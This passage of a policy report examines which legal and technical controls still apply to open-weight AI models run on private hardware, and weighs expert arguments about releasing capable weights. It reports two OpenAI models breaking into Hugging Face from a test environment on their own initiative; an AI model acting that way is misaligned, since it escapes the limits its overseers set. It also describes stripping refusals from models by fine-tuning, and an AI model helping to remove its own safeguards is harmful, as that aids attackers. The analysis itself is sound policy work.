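A limit also has to be enforceable. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Four Macs have about half the computing speed of a single H100.

Electricity use is one of the clues they list. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full load, excluding cooling and the rest of the building. Going by Apple's measurements, four M5 Ultra machines draw at most about 1.2 kilowatts, while a typical home charger for an electric car draws around 7 kilowatts. An electricity company might notice that a household was using more power, but it couldn't tell why from the meter.

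Sales records are another possible source of information. The draft treaty asks governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Four Macs bought together fall below that threshold in computing speed, even though a single 512-gigabyte Mac has more than six times an H100's memory. A government could instead register buyers of computers with very large memories, but the register would mostly list film editors, scientists and programmers, and it would not show what any of them ran.

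Scher and colleagues don't want to monitor consumer computers, because they doubt it is possible and consider it morally undesirable. But they estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and that consumer computers would therefore eventually become dangerous if research continued. This is one of their reasons for wanting to restrict research as well as chips.

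### Export limits and location checks

The United States has restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China since 2022. The 2023 rules set the main threshold at a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100 scores 15,824 and the M5 Ultra about 1,900. The US government has since changed parts of this policy, but its target has been data-centre chips. Export rules also don't apply to someone who buys a computer and uses it in the same country.

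Export limits on data-centre chips could still affect what cluster owners can download. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which need large numbers of these chips to train the next ones. If the limits slow those companies, self-run models everywhere will improve more slowly.

Some American lawmakers also want to know where exported chips end up. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In one proposed method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away.

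Checking a chip's location could expose a smuggled shipment of data-centre chips. For a Mac in its owner's study, it would only confirm that the machine was in the expected country. Checking what a chip is doing is harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could do this securely, and they would start with the chips in large clusters.

### The European Union

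Governments can regulate a model's release, when there is still one identifiable company to deal with. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can add others. By the formula above, Kimi K3 would reach that threshold after 16 trillion training tokens and Muse Spark Open after 40 trillion. Developers of earlier large models have reported using between 15 and 40 trillion, so K3 is probably above the threshold and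 Muse Spark Open may be too.

Kitson presents the release of Muse Spark Open as a way for Meta to take advantage of the exemption. It is doubtful that the model qualifies, even if it has no systemic risk, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines don't count a licence as open source if it restricts commercial use, and Meta's licence sets some commercial limits. In any case, the exemption mainly reduces paperwork.

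The duties for systemic-risk models matter more for safety. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). According to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and require a developer to withdraw the model.

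Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Meta, with revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, 3% would be around $6 billion. That is a strong incentive to comply, but the Commission unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Meta has refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the rules, so it has to show that it complies in another way.

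None of these powers extends to a private cluster. The Act places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Hardly anyone who removes a model's refusals at home would use nearly that much.

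The rules could still improve the models people download. For example, the Commission could ask whether a developer had tested a copy of its model that doesn't refuse requests. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open left unclear whether Meta had done so. The answer wouldn't make much difference unless the Commission asked before the weights went online.

### The United States and China

American law focuses on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it, which under the law includes letting others copy or modify it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements.

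California's threshold is ten times the EU's. Muse Spark Open would cross it only after training on the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens, and K3 after 160 trillion, so the law may cover neither. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. This works for a company that hosts its own model, but the developer of an open-weight model may never hear about an incident on someone else's computer.

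No federal statute appears to require permission to publish a model's weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open weights. The new administration dropped the rule in May. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 encouraged open-weight releases. An executive order that December directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which could weaken the rules in California and New York.

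The US government has been stricter about its own use of Chinese models. TechCentral.ie reported in October 2026 that federal agencies may no longer use DeepSeek. The ban doesn't stop Americans from running a DeepSeek model at home.

China's rules may matter more to cluster owners in other countries, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already released as open source and offers simplified licensing for new open-source exports.

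The weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro are therefore outside the proposed controls. Simplified licensing would still let officials learn of some future releases in advance, and perhaps delay them. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk newsletter, 2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

If China did stop open releases, self-run models would fall further behind closed ones. At release, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind closed models, while K3.1 Pro was two months behind. However, the exemptions suggest that Beijing wants the releases to continue.

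### Licences and hosting sites

A licence sets conditions for using the weights, and a developer can sue someone who breaks them. This works best against businesses, which have lawyers as well as customers and money to lose. A hosting company that offers Muse Spark Open has good reason to follow Meta's terms. With a private cluster, the developer would first have to learn about the breach, and the threat of a copyright lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

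Some licences don't restrict harmful uses. Meta released the smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use as long as people keep the legal notices.

Sites that distribute models have more practical power. Hugging Face can remove a model's page, or make users identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a message board notorious for racist abuse, but some people had already downloaded it.

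Removing a few model pages can affect many users when most downloads come from them. Three modified versions of Qwen4-35B accounted for nearly all of the 10 million downloads reported in about a week. If Hugging Face had removed those three, most casual users would have had to look elsewhere, though some would have found another copy.

Hosting sites may have more influence over frontier-scale models because such large files are expensive to distribute. K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes. At an illustrative price of five cents per gigabyte, each download would cost the distributor $78, and 10,000 downloads would cost $780,000. Few organisations would pay that to give a model away. A site still has to remove a model quickly, because removal doesn't affect anyone who already has the file. An "unrestricted" version of K3.1 Pro was online within a week of the original's release.

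### Recalling a faulty model

If an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, its developer usually has no list of users to contact, as a car maker often does in a recall, and no way to change their copies. Careful users and hosting companies will probably switch to a corrected version, but people who like the fault have no reason to.

The AI Office's power to order a withdrawal has the same limitation. Meta could stop distributing Muse Spark Open, and European hosting companies could stop offering it, but the copies on private drives would still work. California's legislature recognised this in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies under their control. The governor vetoed the bill for other reasons.

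The fault could also be in the model's own behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment on their own initiative, as 高 reports. OpenAI was running those models, so it could stop them. If an open-weight agent turned out to do something similar under certain conditions, each owner would have to notice and switch off their own copy. Owners who leave agents running overnight might not notice for hours.

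Timing therefore matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because a developer can't take weights back after releasing them. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

Some controls apply when someone tries to carry out a plan, so they work the same way whether the plan came from a hosted model, a self-run model or a library.

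DNA-synthesis screening still works for self-run models because a private cluster can write a plan but can't make DNA. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, many of which compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If they find a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. This control applies to hands-on work, and in the laboratory trials AI helped people less with that than with planning.

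Screening isn't universal. The 2024 US framework applied to buyers with federal research money, and in May 2025 an executive order called for its revision. Some companies screen voluntarily, but a supplier that doesn't screen weakens the system for everyone. Unlike with a model's weights, though, the makers of screening software can fix it after release. When researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported a weakness in several screening tools in 2025, most of the tools' makers had already updated them.

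Software patching similarly protects against hacking. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the update, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. Because open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, defenders can use the closed models to search for flaws before open-weight models can find the same ones.

A longer lag gives defenders more time to fix flaws. Suppose they use a new closed model to find 1,000 serious flaws and fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. After four months, 250 would remain unfixed, and after seven months about 90. These rates are invented, and real ones vary widely. Hospitals and factories often run old equipment that nobody updates, so some flaws will outlast any realistic lag.

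Criminal law still applies to people who run their own models. Breaking into a network is illegal whatever software they use, and American law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon or to attempt or conspire to do so. Police can therefore act before anyone is hurt if they learn of a plan in time. If the suspect uses a private cluster, police won't get a tip from an AI provider, so they depend more on informants, suspicious purchases and the suspect's own mistakes.

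Lawmakers can also ban particular AI tools. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate such material or sexually explicit content about people who haven't consented, according to 高. In February 2025, the British government announced plans to make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to generate child abuse images, so police wouldn't have to prove that the owner had used them. Similar bans would be hard to write for general language models, because the same model can help debug a company's software or attack it.

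### What each control covers

| Control | What it covers | Effect on a private cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs, filters, bans and customer checks | Hosted models, including the most capable | None |
| Training thresholds | Developers of large new models | None, because running a model isn't training |
| Chip export limits and location checks | International sales of data-centre chips | None directly; may slow the development of future open models |
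| MIRI's draft limit on unmonitored chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in speed or memory | Might cover four 512 GB Macs because of their memory, but inspectors would struggle to find them |
| EU AI Act | Developers, with stricter duties for systemic-risk models | None after the download; may lead to better testing before it |
| California and New York laws | Disclosure by the largest developers | None |
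| China's draft export controls | Deployment of restricted Chinese models abroad | May delay future downloads; existing open weights are exempt |
| Licences | Businesses and hosting companies that the developer can identify | Very little |
| Removal from hosting sites | New downloads from that site | None on copies already downloaded |
| Recall and correction | Hosted copies and willing users | Only if the owner chooses to update or stop |
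| DNA-synthesis screening | Orders from companies that screen | Same as for any other source of a plan |
| Software patching | Flaws that someone has found and fixed | Same as for any other attacker |
| Criminal law | People who commit, attempt or conspire in crimes | Applies fully, but police get no warning from a provider |

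## Expert arguments and forecasts about wider local access

Few controls apply to a private cluster once its owner has downloaded a model, so experts mostly argue about what should happen before then. Some want developers to publish even very capable models, while others want them to keep the most dangerous ones closed. A third group expects these models' abilities to spread either way and would rather prepare for that.

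### The case for open access

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published a letter defending open-weight models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and IBM among the original signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 by 2 August and interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent American restrictions.

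The signatories argue that relying only on closed models is also unsafe, because outsiders can breach or misuse them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared open models to the open-source software of the 1980s, which met early scepticism and later became a foundation of the internet (Fortune, 2026).

Some signatories have an obvious interest in open models. Nvidia and Dell sell the machines that run them, and start-ups benefit from free ones. Google and OpenAI also signed, which is more surprising because both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. Anthropic did not sign.

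Meta's argument is partly about freedom, including the freedom to run advanced models at home. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes the same point more forcefully, though Alexander is neutral on the policy. Users can own the weights they download, whereas a hosted model stays under a company's control and customers can use it only temporarily. If AI becomes central to the economy, he thinks that difference could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

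Meta also says that open releases help safety research across the field. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings or to test whether its safeguards survive retraining.

There is little evidence on the economic effects of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, but the paper reports finding few studies of open-weight models themselves.

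However, smaller models already provide many of the same benefits. A law firm can keep its files private by running a 30-billion-parameter model locally, and most of the safeguard research described earlier used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Developers could also give selected researchers access to larger models, though developers would then be choosing who evaluates their work. The case for publishing the weights of the most capable models therefore depends on what they add beyond smaller ones.

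Supporters usually answer that the added danger is also small. A serious attack traced to a self-run model would count against this claim, especially if hosted services had already refused to help the same attacker, since that would suggest the attacker had no equally good alternative.

### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk was central to American policy in 2024. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights on the evidence then available. It did not rule out later restrictions, and it wanted the government to collect evidence and be ready to act on it. The Trump administration has since encouraged open releases. Alexander reports that parts of the administration lean against them because the best open models are Chinese, but they have not explicitly asked for a full ban.

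The best-known version of the test comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in 2024. It has six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
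6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) concludes that there is too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and existing tools such as web search. The paper proposes six steps for assessing the risk of a given misuse. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step, estimating this added risk, because the answer depends on what else the attacker could use.

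Suppose 100 people a year attempt some attack, and 1% succeed with a web search alone, 3% with existing open-weight models, and 4% with a newly released one. The release adds three successful attacks a year compared with web search, but only one compared with existing open models. Suppose also that companies host the new model and stop half the attempts made through their servers. Running the model at home then adds two successful attacks a year compared with using the hosted copy.

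These numbers are invented, but they show how people who agree on all the facts can estimate the marginal risk at one, two or three attacks. Attackers who have every option will use the best one, which here is an older open model, so the correct estimate for them is one. The marginal risk is higher for attackers who could not have set up an older model.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Result for Muse Spark Open |
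|---|---|---|
| Web search | Everything the model contributes | Probably substantial, since a third of answers in Tech Against Terrorism's test of other models went meaningfully beyond a search |
| Existing open-weight models | What this release adds | Probably small for anyone who can run Kimi K3, which scores higher on general tests |
| Hosted copy of the same model | What running it privately adds | No extra ability, but no filter, log or account to close |

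The right baseline also depends on hardware. Kimi K3 does not fit on the pair of Macs that Meta advertised, so owners of those Macs should compare Muse Spark Open with the best earlier model that does fit. The release may have added more for them than for people who rent servers.

Hosted closed models are not always a safe alternative to open models. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, according to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). This reduces the marginal risk of an open model that gives similar answers, but a terrorist who asks ChatGPT still risks leaving a record that leads to an arrest.

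Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI's use of this test for gpt-oss because the existing models used for comparison keep changing. They add that OpenAI judged the result itself, without outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing comparable tests. In the example above, ten releases that each added one attack a year would all look acceptable, but together they would raise the annual total from three to thirteen. Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024, would reveal the increase but exaggerate what any single developer could prevent by not releasing its model.

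### The case for withholding the most capable weights

Özcan and colleagues describe open weights as having "no undo button". Waiting therefore makes sense when better evidence is likely to arrive soon.

The irreversibility of releasing a model's weights would matter less if safeguards lasted. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, said that current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, though filtering the training data helps. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that it is questionable whether anyone should release a model that has dangerous abilities and no robust guardrails.

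Some people want governments to enforce this. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, lock down the weights of models that could cause a catastrophe, and build stronger safeguards. Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer and overseen the release of Muse Spark Open. The release is compatible with his proposal if the model is below the level of capability that worried him, and Meta's safety case has to show that it is.

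Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, gives the best reply. She distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to track the most advanced systems can focus on a few enormous data centres, but one that wants to stop novices from making a particular weapon has to restrict a fixed level of capability, which becomes cheaper to reproduce every year.

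If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for about $1.2 million in four years. Far more organisations could then afford to train one, and the controls would have to become more invasive. Toner compares this to a hypothetical world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

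The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium provided a physical bottleneck. Model weights have no such bottleneck because they are files that anyone can copy.

This reply works much better against permanent restrictions than temporary ones. Toner has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two. She supports modest delays too, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how long delays should last and how much enforcement is worthwhile.

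The case for withholding weights would be weaker if other developers published equally dangerous ones soon after a company held back, because its restraint would then gain almost no time. It would also be weaker if models with a given dangerous ability circulated for several years without an increase in the harm they were expected to cause. The release of Kimi K3 has begun to test this for hacking, but its weights have been public for only about four months, and misuse is hard to detect when people run the model themselves.

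### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but he would not campaign for a ban now. He predicts that governments will ignore the danger until criminals cause a modest disaster, and will then react strongly. He thinks hackers using open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but that governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

He applies the same reasoning to biology. The median death toll of the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects even an attack that killed two people to cause a panic and a ban.

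Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. If AI doubled the effectiveness of attacks every two months, going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective would take about nine doublings, or 18 months. The chance of no attempt in that time is about 22% if attempts average one a year, and about 61% if they average one every three years. He thinks AI would probably make attempts more frequent too, and that hacking alone would attract enough attention.

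More importantly, a ban would not remove copies already on private drives, including copies of the model that caused the disaster. Waiting for a warning before imposing a ban is therefore much safer with hosted models.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner's own proposal starts from the time between the best models gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. She calls this window an adaptation buffer, because defenders know roughly what is coming and can prepare. In her diagram it begins once people can clearly forecast the ability:

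> adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

Society can therefore lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability or by forecasting earlier. For AISI's 32-step network attack, the buffer was about three and a half months, from the first closed model's success to the release of Kimi K3's weights. A confident forecast in October 2025 would have lengthened it to more than nine months.

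Toner suggests that governments use the buffer to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, encourage companies to build the newest AI abilities into defensive software, and plan for recovery from large attacks. Her suggestions for biological threats include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

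*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. In a ransomware attack on a hospital, for example, the threat of prosecution might deter the attacker, patched software might keep them out, and offline backups would let the hospital recover if they got in.

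The main objection is that buffers may be too short. Toner said that abilities that first require a world-class computing cluster are often available on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Epoch AI has since estimated that lag at 6 to 12 months. A software company can fix a flaw in that time, but replacing a hospital's old equipment or developing a vaccine usually takes longer. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if progress is very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

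Experience with biology so far is not encouraging. Toner wrote that the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's early 2025 warning that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. In April 2026, Meta could not rule out high biological risk from Muse Spark, and an open model it tested scored higher than Muse Spark on the biological bottlenecks. If those scores reflect real danger, the buffer lasted little more than a year, and DNA screening is still not universal.

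This strategy is easier to test than the others. Defenders could list the serious flaws that a new closed model finds and count how many remain unfixed when open-weight models can find them too. If most were still unfixed each time, the buffers would be doing little good.

### Tiered release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, want stricter conditions for more capable models rather than a simple choice between open and closed. For each level of capability, evaluators would ask whether developers could release a model safely under current conditions and, if not, what additional safeguards it would need. At the highest levels, only verified users might get the weights, and only for approved purposes.

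"Current conditions" include society's defences, so a model could move to a more open tier after hospitals improved their security or DNA suppliers improved their screening. The proposal therefore combines withholding with adaptation. It also avoids the marginal-risk test's shifting standard, because another company's reckless release would not automatically make the next one acceptable.

The restricted tiers would be fragile, however, because a single leak would make the weights public. If 500 organisations had a copy and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. Developers would also have to accept the same tiers. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard, and one company could publish the kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release. If a developer outside the system regularly published equivalent weights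 within a few months, the tiers would do little more than briefly delay public access.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed and work backwards to the likely causes. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and others used this method in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a Belfer Center paper published on 15 October 2026. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

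Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the team counts an event as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. Some AI laws use the same thresholds. Casper hopes the paper will help prevent the first such event or, failing that, help people respond quickly enough to prevent a second.

He also forecast that a very large AI-enabled terrorist incident would probably result from either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model at the frontier. The forecast would be wrong if the attacker got around strong safeguards on a closed model, or used a closed model well behind the frontier.

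The forecast might be hard to prove wrong in practice, because any closed model that had helped cause a disaster would look poorly safeguarded afterward. One could already describe all four leading chatbots that way based on the Government Accountability Office's results, which would leave few models that could contradict the forecast. A fair test would need a standard for safeguards fixed in advance, such as a minimum refusal rate on a named benchmark.

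The forecast also does not distinguish between hosted and self-run open-weight models. It would come true even if the attacker owned no special hardware and used Kimi K3 through a hosting company. Investigators might never learn where the model had run.

### Analysts who expect gradual change

Many terrorism researchers expect less dramatic effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups tend to be cautious about technology, because a bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce resources and can expose the whole group. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. CSIS expects AI to make inexperienced attackers modestly more competent, and sees propaganda and recruitment among terrorists' most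 important uses of it.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* also finds that many of the predicted threats remain hypothetical. The CSIS brief quotes this judgement, so the two sources are not fully independent.

AI could make conventional attacks much deadlier. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed 5 people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. He also argues that easier access to information matters even when it is already public, because more people will use it.

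These analysts and the Belfer team may both be right. The Belfer predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so a truck bomb built with a chatbot's help would not count, however many people it killed. The predictions are also about the first major attack of a rare kind, which could happen even if guns and bombs remain the usual weapons for decades.

The gradual view would be hard to defend if a small group with no specialist training used AI to make an effective nerve agent, or if bombings by lone attackers began to regularly kill more than a hundred people. Evidence that terrorists merely use AI would not refute it. Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, who said they had begun using AI years ago, and CSIS itself cites a man accused over a 2025 bombing in Delhi who reportedly learned about rockets from YouTube and ChatGPT.

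Brobst wants AI companies to hire experts on conventional weapons, help police identify suspicious accounts and make models refuse more requests about weapons. Only the refusals would still apply to a model that someone runs on their own computers, and that person could remove them.
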